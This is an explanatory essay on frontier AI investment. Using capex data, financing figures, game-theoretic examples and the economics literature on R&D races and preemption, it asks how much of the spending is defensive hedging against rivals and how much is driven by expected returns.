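# Defensive hedging in frontier AI investment: how far fear of rivals drives the race

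## Who pays for frontier AI and what is in dispute

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Training these models and running them for customers takes huge numbers of specialised chips, as well as buildings, cooling and electricity. A few American companies pay for most of this. In early 2026, the spending plans of four of them passed $630 billion, a sum Fortune compared to Sweden's annual output.

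People dispute why the companies spend so much. One explanation is that they expect to earn the money back. Another is that they fear having nothing comparable if a rival succeeds. Economists would call spending driven by this fear *defensive hedging*. A company pays for a capability to limit its losses if a rival succeeds, and it would spend less if it expected its rivals to stop.

### The size of the bill

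Most of the money is capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on things that last for years rather than on wages or electricity. For AI, that is mainly data centres, the chips and network equipment inside them, and power supply. The largest spenders are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google (owned by Alphabet). Meta usually counts as one too, though it builds mostly for its own products.

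*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) examines the filings of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital expenditure rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. As of June, the forecast for 2026 was $755 billion, based mostly on what the companies' managers had told investors. The forecast of $1,090 billion for 2027 is less certain. No company had issued a figure for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated it from leases, contracts and orders in the filings.

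Capex at these companies was 0.6% of US gross domestic product in 2022 and is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the companies spend worldwide.

By the end of October the plans had grown. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put 2026 capex at up to $828 billion, also for five companies, but with SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, in place of Oracle. The last column of the table gives the October figures, and the other columns come from Wachter and Wachter.

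| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2027 (June estimate) | 2026 (October plans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 285 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 255 | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 250 | about 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 195 | up to 145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | 105 | – |
| SpaceX | – | – | – | – | up to 88 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 | up to 828 |

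For the four companies on both lists, the 2026 total rose from $690 billion to at most $740 billion. About $50 billion of the $73 billion gap between the two lists' totals is therefore either a real increase in planned spending or the difference between the middle of a range and its top. The rest comes from replacing Oracle with SpaceX.

Capex also covers much that is unrelated to frontier AI. Wachter and Wachter note that the older, flat level of spending went on warehouses, logistics, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Amazon's 2026 budget includes robots and satellites. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in third-quarter capex, or about 65%, according to *Follow the CAPEX* by the analyst Fitzgerald (2026), and some of that cloud spending serves customers who want plain storage or databases. SpaceX's AI spending is even harder to isolate. In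 June, Wachter and Wachter expected xAI to spend about $40 billion in 2026, less than half of what SpaceX as a whole now plans to spend. The remainder could be for rockets and satellites, or AI spending that the company added later.

The five companies' capex also omits some AI spending. Smaller owners of AI data centres such as CoreWeave, together with xAI, spent roughly another $40 billion in 2025. Some of Oracle's customers buy their own chips and install them in Oracle's buildings, so those chips aren't counted in Oracle's capex. If the five companies' ordinary business still needs as much capex as it did in 2022, around $600 billion of the $755 billion would be left for AI, though this is only a crude guess at the order of magnitude.

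### Where the money comes from

The hyperscalers pay first from operating cash flow, the cash a company takes in from its ordinary operations. What remains after capex is free cash flow, and these companies used to have a lot of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies on the October list had negative free cash flow, with Microsoft the exception. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

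A single quarter's cash flow can mislead because large payments bunch together. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion by Fitzgerald's count, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Together they could still cover their capex from operating cash flow, but by a shrinking margin. This is consistent with a London research firm's projection, which *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September. The companies are not in financial trouble either. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) notes that Meta holds over $82 billion in cash and securities.

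Hyperscalers also borrow to fund AI. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a typical circular deal, a cloud company buys shares in an AI laboratory, which then spends the money on renting the cloud company's computers.

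The companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have relied mainly on investors' money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in its own offering that June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic had little immediate need for the money. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), it had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion of that.

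Customers have started to cover more of the cost, at least at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, and that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the same months is mostly an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had risen in value. The operating loss was $693 million. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its sales keep growing very fast or investors keep paying.

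Adding the laboratories' computing bills to the hyperscalers' capex would count the same machines twice. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Amazon's capex already includes the cost of those chips.

Governments also pay for frontier AI by buying computing and AI models and by funding research and military projects. This spending is separate from company capex, and it is hard to total because many agencies share it and some of their budgets are secret. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune that if the companies build too much, state, local and federal governments would be among the buyers of the surplus. Governments can fear rivals too, though they are more likely to fear a military loss than a commercial one.

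### Return or fear

The standard test of an investment is its net present value (NPV), which is the value today of its expected gains minus its costs. Later gains count for less because the investor could have earned something elsewhere in the meantime. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI investors want a 15% annual return and that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value every year. To break even, $100 of equipment must then bring in about $40 after running costs in its first year, with $15 going to the investors and $25 making up for the lost value. Equipment worth $755 billion would have to bring in around $300 billion.

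The amount AI must earn to cover this spending is probably lower, because some of the money goes on long-lived assets. Alphabet told investors that about 35% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on data centres, which last between seven and forty years. The amount is still large for a young product.

On the expected-return reading, the companies expect to clear this hurdle. Decent evidence supports this. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48%. Microsoft told investors that demand still exceeded its capacity. At the end of March, Microsoft's customers had signed contracts for $627 billion of services that it had yet to deliver, 99% more than a year before. Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that the companies are building in step with demand.

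Some of the largest customers are also in the AI race. Fortune attributed the doubling of Microsoft's order book to OpenAI. If OpenAI rents computers partly because it is afraid of falling behind Anthropic, Microsoft's expected return may be sound but still depend on OpenAI's fear. Orders from hospitals or banks would be much better evidence that the return could continue after the race ends.

On the fear reading, companies invest in AI to protect the business they already have. Alphabet's search business, for example, brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, but its growth slowed to 12%, from 17% in the previous quarter, and Chittum reports that investors worry AI will take some of that business. A company with that much to lose might well pay for AI even at a poor return. Thill thinks technology companies worry only about not doing enough. That remark fits either reading, because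 a company that builds too little may lose its business to a rival or may simply miss out on a profit.

Both readings are about what managers believe, and managers can be wrong, so a bad outcome for investors would not prove that fear drove the spending. Wachter and Wachter recall the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for customers who never came.

An example with illustrative figures makes the difference between the readings more exact. Suppose two cloud companies must each decide whether to spend another $100 billion on data centres. If only one builds, it gets back $90 billion in today's money, and its rival loses $40 billion of existing business. If both build, they share the customers and each gets back $75 billion. The table shows one company's gain or loss compared with neither building.

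| $ billion | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 0 | −40 |
| Company builds | −10 | −25 |

If the company expects its rival to hold back, it does best to hold back too. If it expects the rival to build, it should build, since losing $25 billion is better than losing $40 billion. Game theorists call a game with these incentives for both players an assurance game. It has two equilibria, or combinations of choices in which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both companies hold back, and in the other, both build.

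If one number changes, so that a company building alone gains $10 billion instead of losing $10 billion, building becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both to build, and each ends up $25 billion worse off than if both had held back.

NPV alone cannot show whether a company is investing for return or out of fear of a rival. A careful finance department compares building with not building. If the rival is going to build anyway, not building means a loss of $40 billion, so the data centres have an NPV of plus $15 billion and look like a good investment. Yet in the assurance game, the company would drop the whole project if it were sure that the rival would hold back. Telling the two motives apart requires knowing what the company would do if its rivals stopped, which its accounts cannot show.

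If companies build because they expect to earn the money back, they still have that reason when a rival promises to slow down, so a government that wants a slower race has to make the spending less profitable or forbid it. If they build mainly because their rivals do, a pause that each company can verify might remove their reason to build, and some might welcome it.

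## What makes an investment defensive

A company's defensive spending is what it would cut if its managers became certain that no rival would improve its AI any further. Its *defensive share* is that amount as a fraction of its current spending. For example, a company that spends $100 billion a year, but would spend $70 billion if its managers had that certainty, has a defensive share of 30%.

In the thought experiment, the rivals stop advancing but keep competing with what they have. If they disappeared, the company would become a monopoly and its budget would change for other reasons. The guarantee that they will stop also has to be complete, since a company that thinks its rivals will probably stop still has a reason to protect itself.

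Some spending would disappear if a rival stopped advancing, but for reasons unrelated to defence. Microsoft rents computers to OpenAI, which also competes with it. If OpenAI stopped advancing, Microsoft would cancel some servers because it had lost a customer's orders. A fair calculation therefore holds customers' orders constant. If a chief executive fears rivals but would have built the same data centres anyway, the defensive share of that investment is zero.

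### Losing money against today's profits

The cloud companies in the earlier example knew what their rival would do, but real managers have to guess. A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the guess. Two firms each earn 100 from an existing business, and each can add AI at a cost of 30. If only one firm builds AI, it gains 20 before that cost, and the other loses 80. If both build, each loses 20 and also pays the 30.

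| One firm's profit after the cost of AI | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 100 | 20 |
| Firm builds | 90 | 50 |

If only one firm builds, it gains much less than its rival loses. The difference of 60 probably goes to customers, through lower prices or better products, so an outcome that is bad for both firms may still be good for the public.

AI's *stand-alone return* is what it would earn after costs if no rival built it too. Here that is 20 minus 30, or minus 10, so AI loses money compared with today's profit of 100. But if the rival is going to build, the firm can no longer keep that 100. It will make 20 if it doesn't build and 50 if it does, so the same AI is worth plus 30.

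Let *q* be the chance that the rival builds. The firm's expected profit is 90 − 40*q* if it builds and 100 − 80*q* if it holds back, so building changes its expected profit by 40*q* − 10, which is positive when *q* exceeds 25%. When *q* is 50%, building raises expected profit by 10.

As with the cloud companies, the hedge has a positive net present value, so an investment can be both a hedge and expected to earn a return. The finance director can truthfully tell shareholders that the company invests only where it expects a return, although its defensive share is 100%. If both firms build, their profits halve even though neither made a mistake.

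Finance departments can miss this by using the wrong baseline. Isegoria's *Innovation Killers* (2009), a blog post, quotes the management scholar Clayton Christensen and colleagues on analysts' common error of comparing a project with a future in which the company does nothing and stays as healthy as it is now. HFMA's *Innovation and Disruption*, written for finance managers, describes the same error. An analyst who made it would value AI at minus 10 even if the rival had already started building.

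Correcting the error gives managers more room for judgement, and perhaps for wishful thinking, because nobody can observe *q*. Raising the estimate from 20% to 30% turns an expected loss of 2 into an expected gain of 2, so a manager who already wants the project can justify it with a slightly gloomier forecast.

### How far it resembles a financial hedge

In finance, a hedge is an asset that pays when its owner's main business suffers. An airline worried about fuel prices can buy contracts that rise in value with the price of oil. The firm's AI works the same way. Compared with holding back, building AI costs the firm 10 if the rival holds back and saves it 30 if the rival builds. An insurance policy with a premium of 10 and a payout of 40 would have the same effect. The cover is partial, since the firm still falls from 100 to 50 if the rival builds.

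An airline's contracts do not make oil noticeably more expensive, but each firm's defensive investment in AI makes the event it insures against more likely. A firm's AI takes business from its rival, which gives the rival a reason to build AI as well.

A company could instead buy shares in its rival, which would pay off if the rival succeeded, without building a second set of data centres. But the shares pay only out of what the rival gains. In the example, a rival that builds alone ends up with 90, less than it had before, so no number of its shares would make up for a loss of 80. Buying shares works better in markets where the winner keeps most of what the losers lose.

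### The economists' two baselines

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests minus a baseline, the profit it would earn if it did not. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered a monopolist that faces no competition in either its old technology or a new one. This firm keeps its present profit if it does nothing, so it gains only the increase from innovating. A newcomer with no profit to lose gains the full amount, so it has a stronger incentive. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the *replacement effect*. The effect depends on the old profit being safe, because a monopolist that is about to lose that profit to a rival no longer gives it up by innovating.

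In the late 1980s, economists separated the two baselines in models of research races. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, argued that the outcome of technological competition between firms, or between countries, depends on two forces, the profit incentive and the competitive threat. Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, define the profit incentive as the winner's profit minus the firm's current profit, and the competitive threat as the winner's profit minus the loser's. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, had called the same two differences the "stand-alone incentive" and the "incentive to pre-empt".

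Delbono and Lambertini put both into a race in which firms spend on research until one of them succeeds and takes the prize. Each firm's chance of succeeding in a given year rises with its own spending. Write *W* for the winner's yearly profit, *L* for a loser's and *C* for each firm's profit before anyone has won. Let *H* be the rivals' combined chance of success per year and *r* the yearly rate at which firms discount the future. The two incentives then enter the condition for a firm's best research effort as the sum

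(*W* − *C*) + (*H* / *r*) × (*W* − *L*)

If the rivals have no chance of succeeding, *H* is zero and only the profit incentive remains, as in the thought experiment about guaranteed rivals. Suppose the profits in the two-firm example were yearly, so that *W* is 120, *C* is 100 and *L* is 20. With a discount rate of 10% and a 5% yearly chance that a rival succeeds, the profit incentive contributes 20 to the sum and the threat contributes 50. The defensive share of *spending* would not be exactly 50/70, because each extra dollar of research produces less progress than the last, and because *H* also affects other parts of the condition.

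Rearranging the full condition shows that a stronger rival makes a firm spend more whenever the firm's place in the race is worth more to it than having lost. Katz and Shapiro studied the exception, in which a loser can license or imitate the discovery. The loser may then benefit from the rival's success, and the usual results about research races need not apply. A company that could cheaply copy a rival's model within a few months would have little to hedge against and might prefer to let the rival pay for the research.

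Frontier AI also differs from a race for a single prize, in which winning shuts the rival out. Several companies can own similar AI models, so building one usually does not shut a rival out. The figures from the example, which leave out the cost of AI, separate the two effects.

| Comparison | Difference | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Having AI alone, against today's profit | 120 − 100 = 20 | Profit incentive |
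| Having AI alone, against facing a rival that alone has AI | 120 − 20 = 100 | Competitive threat |
| Both having AI, against facing a rival that alone has AI | 80 − 20 = 60 | Value of catching up |

The threat is 100, but a firm that cannot stop its rival can gain only 60 of that, by catching up, so a pure hedge is worth 60 before costs. The other 40 is the advantage of having AI alone instead of sharing the market, and a firm gets it only by keeping the rival out.

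Some models rule out this kind of hedging by assumption. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2022), in *Research Joint Ventures*, assume that escaping competition (the 20 in the table's first row) is worth more than catching up. A rival's success then makes a firm's own innovation less valuable, so the firm would want AI most if it were sure that the rival would never have it. The two-firm example assumes the opposite, which seems plausible for a company with a large existing business that a rival's AI could take, such as Google with its search engine. That assumption is less plausible for a start-up with no older business to protect.

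### When trust is enough and when it is not

With the original numbers, the two firms play an assurance game, as the cloud companies did. If the gain from building alone rises from 20 to 35, a firm that does so ends up with 105, more than the 100 it gets if neither builds. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms build and end up with 50 each.

The defensive share falls from 100% to zero because AI now has a stand-alone return of plus 5, so each firm would build it even if it were sure its rival would not. The firms have as much reason as before to regret the race, but a guarantee from the rival would no longer change what they do. A single yes-or-no project is either entirely defensive or not defensive at all. A real budget contains many projects, some worth doing even if the rival holds back and others worth doing only if the rival advances, so its defensive share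 can be anywhere from zero to 100%.

In the assurance game, a firm that breaks an agreement to hold back gets 90 instead of 100. Neither firm has a reason to cheat if it believes the other will keep its word, and inspections help by giving each firm grounds for that belief. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains 5 by cheating even if it trusts its rival completely, so the agreement needs enforcement.

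A fine for building would have to exceed 5 to remove the temptation to build when the rival holds back. A fine between 5 and 30 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each firm would still need to trust the other to hold back. Only a fine above 30 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

The same switch occurs between countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two countries developing AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated programme. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

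A country with a normal programme has a chance *x*, below one-half, of beating an accelerated rival. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from one-half to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 20. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 10, but mutual restraint is stable if it is 30. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, since it will bear the shared cost anyway.

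Countries can sometimes enforce restraint without a court. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one succeeds. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. The threat works best when success is unlikely to come soon, because a country that accelerates and wins in the same round escapes punishment. Each country must also be able to see what the other is doing.

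Even in the assurance game, a firm should hold back only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will too. A firm that wrongly trusts its rival gets 20 instead of 50, while one that wrongly distrusts its rival gets 90 instead of 100, so misplaced trust loses three times as much. Restraint is harder to sustain with more rivals. If a firm has three rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of building, the chance that at least one builds is about 27%, which is above the 25% limit. If one builder is enough to do the damage, the firm should build, even though it is 90% sure of each rival.

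Doubts about a rival's motives can have the same effect. Suppose a firm has the payoffs in the original table but thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is an enthusiast who expects to gain 35 from building alone. An enthusiast would build whatever the firm did, and that risk is enough to make the firm build too. If the rival is not an enthusiast but has the same doubts, it also builds, and the two end up in a race that neither wanted. To avoid this, both firms must be willing to hold back, and each must know that the other is willing and that the other knows the same about it.

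Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find a similar role for trust in a model where development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

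Secrecy makes restraint harder still. In a second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting.

### Motives that look like hedging

*Preemption* means investing earlier than one otherwise would, to keep a rival from succeeding first. It is meant to change what the rival can do, while a hedge is useful even after the rival has succeeded. Gilbert notes that preemption can work if a head start helps a firm secure an exclusive right to an innovation. Without such a right, several firms can invest at the same time and each reasonably hope for a return.

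A ten-year contract for scarce electricity is hard to classify because it both lets a company run its own AI if a rival succeeds (a hedge) and keeps the power from the rival (preemption). A guarantee that rivals would not advance could remove both reasons for signing, so an estimate of the defensive share that relies on the guarantee alone will include some preemption. To separate the two, one would have to know whether the company would still sign if the rival could get equally good power elsewhere. If it would, the contract is at least partly a hedge.

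A company may also spend a little now for the right, but not the obligation, to make a larger investment later. Economists call this right a *real option*. A firm with no rivals might buy one, for example by reserving land for a data centre until it knows how many customers want AI. Another company might keep a small research team so that it can catch up quickly if a rival makes a breakthrough. The team is an option, because the company can decide later whether to expand it, and also a hedge, because a rival's success would make it valuable. If the company would dismiss the team on learning that its rivals had stopped for good, the team's cost belongs in the defensive share.

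*Herding* is hardest to tell apart from hedging when a rival announces a huge data centre and a company responds with its own. The company may have raised its estimate of *q*, which is a reason to hedge. Or it may have raised its estimate of what AI would earn because it suspects the rival knows something about future demand, which is one form of herding. In the other form, managers copy rivals to protect their careers, since a manager who fails along with everyone else usually gets less blame than one who fails alone.

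If the rival later cancels its project, a company that was hedging may cut its own budget because it has less to fear. A company that was herding, or copying the rival's judgement about demand, may also cut because it concludes that demand is weak. The reason for the cancellation can help to tell the two apart. If a court stops the project over a planning dispute, the company learns nothing about demand, so it has a new reason to cut only if it was hedging.

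People at an AI laboratory may have the "better us than them" motive, believing that a careless competitor would endanger everyone and that the world is safer with their own laboratory in front. They might gladly stop if everyone else did, as a company that was hedging would. But they want to prevent a loss to the world, and they might accept a poor return, or even the ruin of their company, to do so.

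Most such laboratories also have customers to lose, so they may be investing both for safety and to protect revenue, and a pause by all rivals would weaken both motives. The two motives lead to different decisions if the leading rival is as careful as the laboratory itself. A laboratory that cared only about safety could then let the rival win, but one protecting its revenue would have to keep spending, because a careful rival can still take its customers.

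## Investing early to keep a rival out

A company trying to keep a rival out spends sooner, and often more, than it would without a rival. If the rival enters the market anyway, the company gains little from the extra spending.

Economists have modelled the race to innovate since the 1960s, usually with one established firm (the incumbent) and one newcomer, and they disagree about which tries harder. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how safe the incumbent's existing profit is and whether a firm can know in advance when its spending will lead to success.

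### What the incumbent gives up

In Arrow's 1962 model, which Gilbert sets out, an invention cuts the cost of making a product. Suppose that the number of units customers buy is 20 minus the price. A monopolist whose cost is 12 per unit does best to charge 16, which sells 4 units and makes a profit of 16. With an invention that lowers the cost to 8, it would charge 14, sell 6 units and make a profit of 36, so the invention is worth 20 to it.

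If many firms instead make the product at a cost of 12, competition pushes the price down to 12 and none of them earns a profit. An inventor with sole rights to the cheaper process can then charge just under 12, sell 8 units and earn 32. That is less than the monopolist's 36, but all of it is gain because the inventor had no earlier profit to replace, which is the replacement effect.

Arrow called an invention *drastic* if it makes the old technology worthless. If the cost fell to 2, the inventor's most profitable price would be 11, and nobody using the old process could match that without a loss. Whoever made the invention would earn 81, but the monopolist would gain only 65 because it would give up the 16 it already earns.

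The result is less certain for new products than for cheaper ways of making existing ones. Gilbert points out that a monopolist may be able to sell both an old product and a new one to different customers. Google can do this with its search engine and a chatbot, so its replacement effect may be smaller than one would expect from the size of its search business.

### Outbidding the newcomer

Arrow's monopolist can be slow to innovate because nobody else can invent a replacement for its technology. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analyzed a case where a newcomer can compete for the invention. They assumed that a firm knows in advance when its research will succeed, and that spending more brings that date forward. The race then works like an auction, and the firm willing to spend the most wins the patent.

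Suppose the incumbent earns 80 today. With the patent it would remain alone in the market and earn 100. If the newcomer gets the patent, the two firms share the market and earn 30 each. The newcomer will pay up to 30. The incumbent will pay up to 70, the difference between 100 and 30, so it can win by spending slightly more than 30. Writing *M* for the monopoly profit and *D* for each firm's profit when they share the market, the incumbent outbids the newcomer whenever

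*M* − *D* > *D*, or *M* > 2*D*

The monopoly profit must exceed the two firms' combined duopoly profits. It usually does, since a monopolist can sell both products without competing on price.

Today's profit of 80 does not enter the calculation. Somebody is certain to get the patent, so the incumbent cannot keep its current position by doing nothing, and the replacement effect disappears. The incumbent would buy the patent even if it planned never to use it, because its profit would stay at 80 instead of falling to 30, and that difference of 50 is still more than the newcomer would pay.

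This holds only if a single patent is enough to keep rivals out of the market. If newcomers could reach the same customers by three separate routes, each worth 30 to the firm that took it, the incumbent would have to spend 90 to protect 70, so it would do better to let a rival in.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result also requires firms to be unable to sell their patents. Suppose the research would cost the newcomer 10 and the incumbent 25. The newcomer can invent the product and sell the patent to the incumbent for a price between 30 and 70, which leaves both better off than sharing the market would. If such sales are possible, Salant argued, the more efficient newcomer always wins the race, and the incumbent has no reason to do research just to invent the product first. The incumbent may still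 keep its monopoly by buying the patent. A competition authority that blocks such purchases could therefore give incumbents a reason to race.

### When nobody knows the date

Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied to Gilbert and Newbery with a model in which firms cannot know when their research will succeed. The incumbent keeps its present profit until some firm succeeds, so the replacement effect returns: if the incumbent speeds up its research, it tends to replace its own profit sooner. For a drastic invention, Reinganum found that the incumbent invests less than its challenger and is less likely to win the patent.

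The condition from Delbono and Lambertini's model, given earlier, shows how both sides can be right. It adds the profit incentive, *W* − *C*, to *H*/*r* times the competitive threat, *W* − *L*, where *H* is the rival's yearly chance of success and *r* is the discount rate, again 10%. For the drastic invention, suppose the incumbent earns 40 today, and the winner will earn 100 and the loser nothing. For the modest one, the figures are those of the patent auction. In both cases, a newcomer has no profit today.

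| Rival's yearly chance of success | Drastic invention: incumbent | Drastic invention: newcomer | Modest invention: incumbent | Modest invention: newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 5% | 110 | 150 | 55 | 45 |
| 50% | 560 | 600 | 370 | 180 |

With no threat from a rival, the newcomer has the stronger incentive to invest in both inventions, as Arrow found. For a drastic invention, the newcomer's incentive remains larger by 40, the incumbent's old profit, but this gap matters less as the rival gets closer to success. For a modest invention, the incumbent has the stronger incentive once the rival's chance of success exceeds 2.5% a year, because only the incumbent can preserve a monopoly.

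An incumbent may therefore look complacent for years and then spend heavily within a short time simply because its managers have raised their estimate of *H*, even if their character hasn't changed.

### How early the first firm moves

In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modelled two firms deciding when to adopt an existing technology that gets cheaper every year. Waiting saves money, but the first firm to adopt earns more until the other follows. Fudenberg later modelled AI races with Koh.

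In an invented example, two firms can adopt a technology that will be useful for ten years. A firm earns 10 a year if it alone has the technology, 4 a year if both have it, and nothing from this market without it. Adoption costs 74 now, and the price falls each year to 54, 37, 25, 16, 9 and, after six years, 4. The price hardly falls after that, so a firm that has let its rival go first does best to adopt after six years. It then earns 16 over the remaining four years and pays 4, which leaves 12.

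| Year in which the first firm adopts | Cost | First firm's total profit | Follower's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 54 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| 3 | 25 | 21 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 12 |

Each firm would most like to go first in year 3 and make 21. But the other firm would rather move in year 2 and make 19 than follow and make 12, so the first firm has a reason to move earlier still. The date of the first move keeps getting earlier until it reaches year 1, when going first is worth no more than following. Economists call this *rent equalisation*, because competition to be first has eliminated the whole advantage ("rent") of leading.

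A firm that was sure its rival would never adopt would also choose year 3 and pay 25. Fear of the rival raises that payment to 54. The guarantee in the definition of the defensive share would therefore remove 29 of the 54, even though all 29 is preemption, not hedging.

The result has limits. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that profits need not become equal when there are more than two firms. If going first brings only a small gain, both firms may wait and adopt late together. When demand is uncertain, waiting has its own value, which may lead the first firm to delay.

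Ignorance about the rival has the opposite effect. In *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, Hsu and Lambrecht model a challenger that knows everything about an incumbent, while the incumbent does not know the challenger's costs. Even a small chance that the challenger will move first gives the incumbent a reason to invest at the point where it would be equally well off letting the challenger win. An incumbent facing a secretive start-up could therefore give up most of its advantage to guard against a rival that may be far from ready.

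### When the firm behind gives up

A threatening rival can also lead a firm to spend less. Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed this in 1985 for races in which firms watch each other's progress. Suppose a prize is worth 100, and the leader must spend another 40 on research to reach it and the laggard another 70. Either would finish if it were alone. But the leader has less left to spend, so it can outlast any challenge. Any further spending by the laggard would be wasted, so it stops, and the leader can then finish at its own pace.

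The lead a firm needs to keep a rival out depends on how research works. The 1983 article *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* compares two extremes. If progress is certain, an arbitrarily small advantage lets the leader keep its rival out while behaving like a monopolist. At the other extreme, past research doesn't improve a firm's current chance of a discovery, so no firm can pull ahead and all of them compete hard until one succeeds.

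Most real research falls between these two cases. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, progress depends partly on luck, so a laggard still has some chance of winning. The leader still tries harder than the laggard, and both try hardest when they are close together. *Two Ways to the Top* has the same pattern, but adds a riskier method that lets a firm overtake the leader with one success. A laggard switches to this method when the gap becomes large enough.

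In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) found conditions in which the firm that is behind works to catch up. Firms in this model build up knowledge that stays useful, so a leader with a large stock of it can ease off.

A lagging firm has the strongest reason to quit when second place is worth nothing. In the two-firm AI example, catching up was worth 60 before costs, so a firm with no hope of leading would still invest. Discouragement therefore weakens preemption more than it weakens hedging.

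### Hard disks, processors and cars

In the hard disk industry, established firms repeatedly lost their lead. In the 1990s, 3.5-inch disks replaced the 5.25-inch disks that desktop computers had used in the 1980s. New firms were quicker than established ones to make the smaller disks. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) used industry data from 1981 to 1998 to study why.

For established firms, the new product would eat into sales of their old one, which is called *cannibalisation* or the replacement effect. They also had a reason to move early to deter newcomers, and their costs of switching might have been higher or lower than a newcomer's. To separate these forces, Igami (2011 draft) first estimated how readily buyers swapped one format for the other, then worked out production costs and how much profit firms would make depending on how many were in the market. Igami finally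 found the switching costs that best fitted the firms' actual decisions to enter, switch or leave.

Igami used the model to simulate the industry's history with one motive removed at a time. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of such studies, describes the results. To remove cannibalisation, Igami split every established firm into a company that made old disks and an independent one that could make new disks, and the gap between newcomers and established firms in adopting the new format shrank by 57%. To remove preemption, Igami assumed that newcomers would not react to established firms' moves, and the number of established firms that eventually made the new disks fell by 38%. Established firms also had lower switching costs than newcomers, which rules out the popular explanation that large old companies are too clumsy to change.

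The 57% and the 38% measure different things, so their sizes cannot be compared. Established firms were late to switch even though switching cost them less and they had a strong reason to preempt rivals. Their wish to protect the old business held them back, even though they were losing it anyway.

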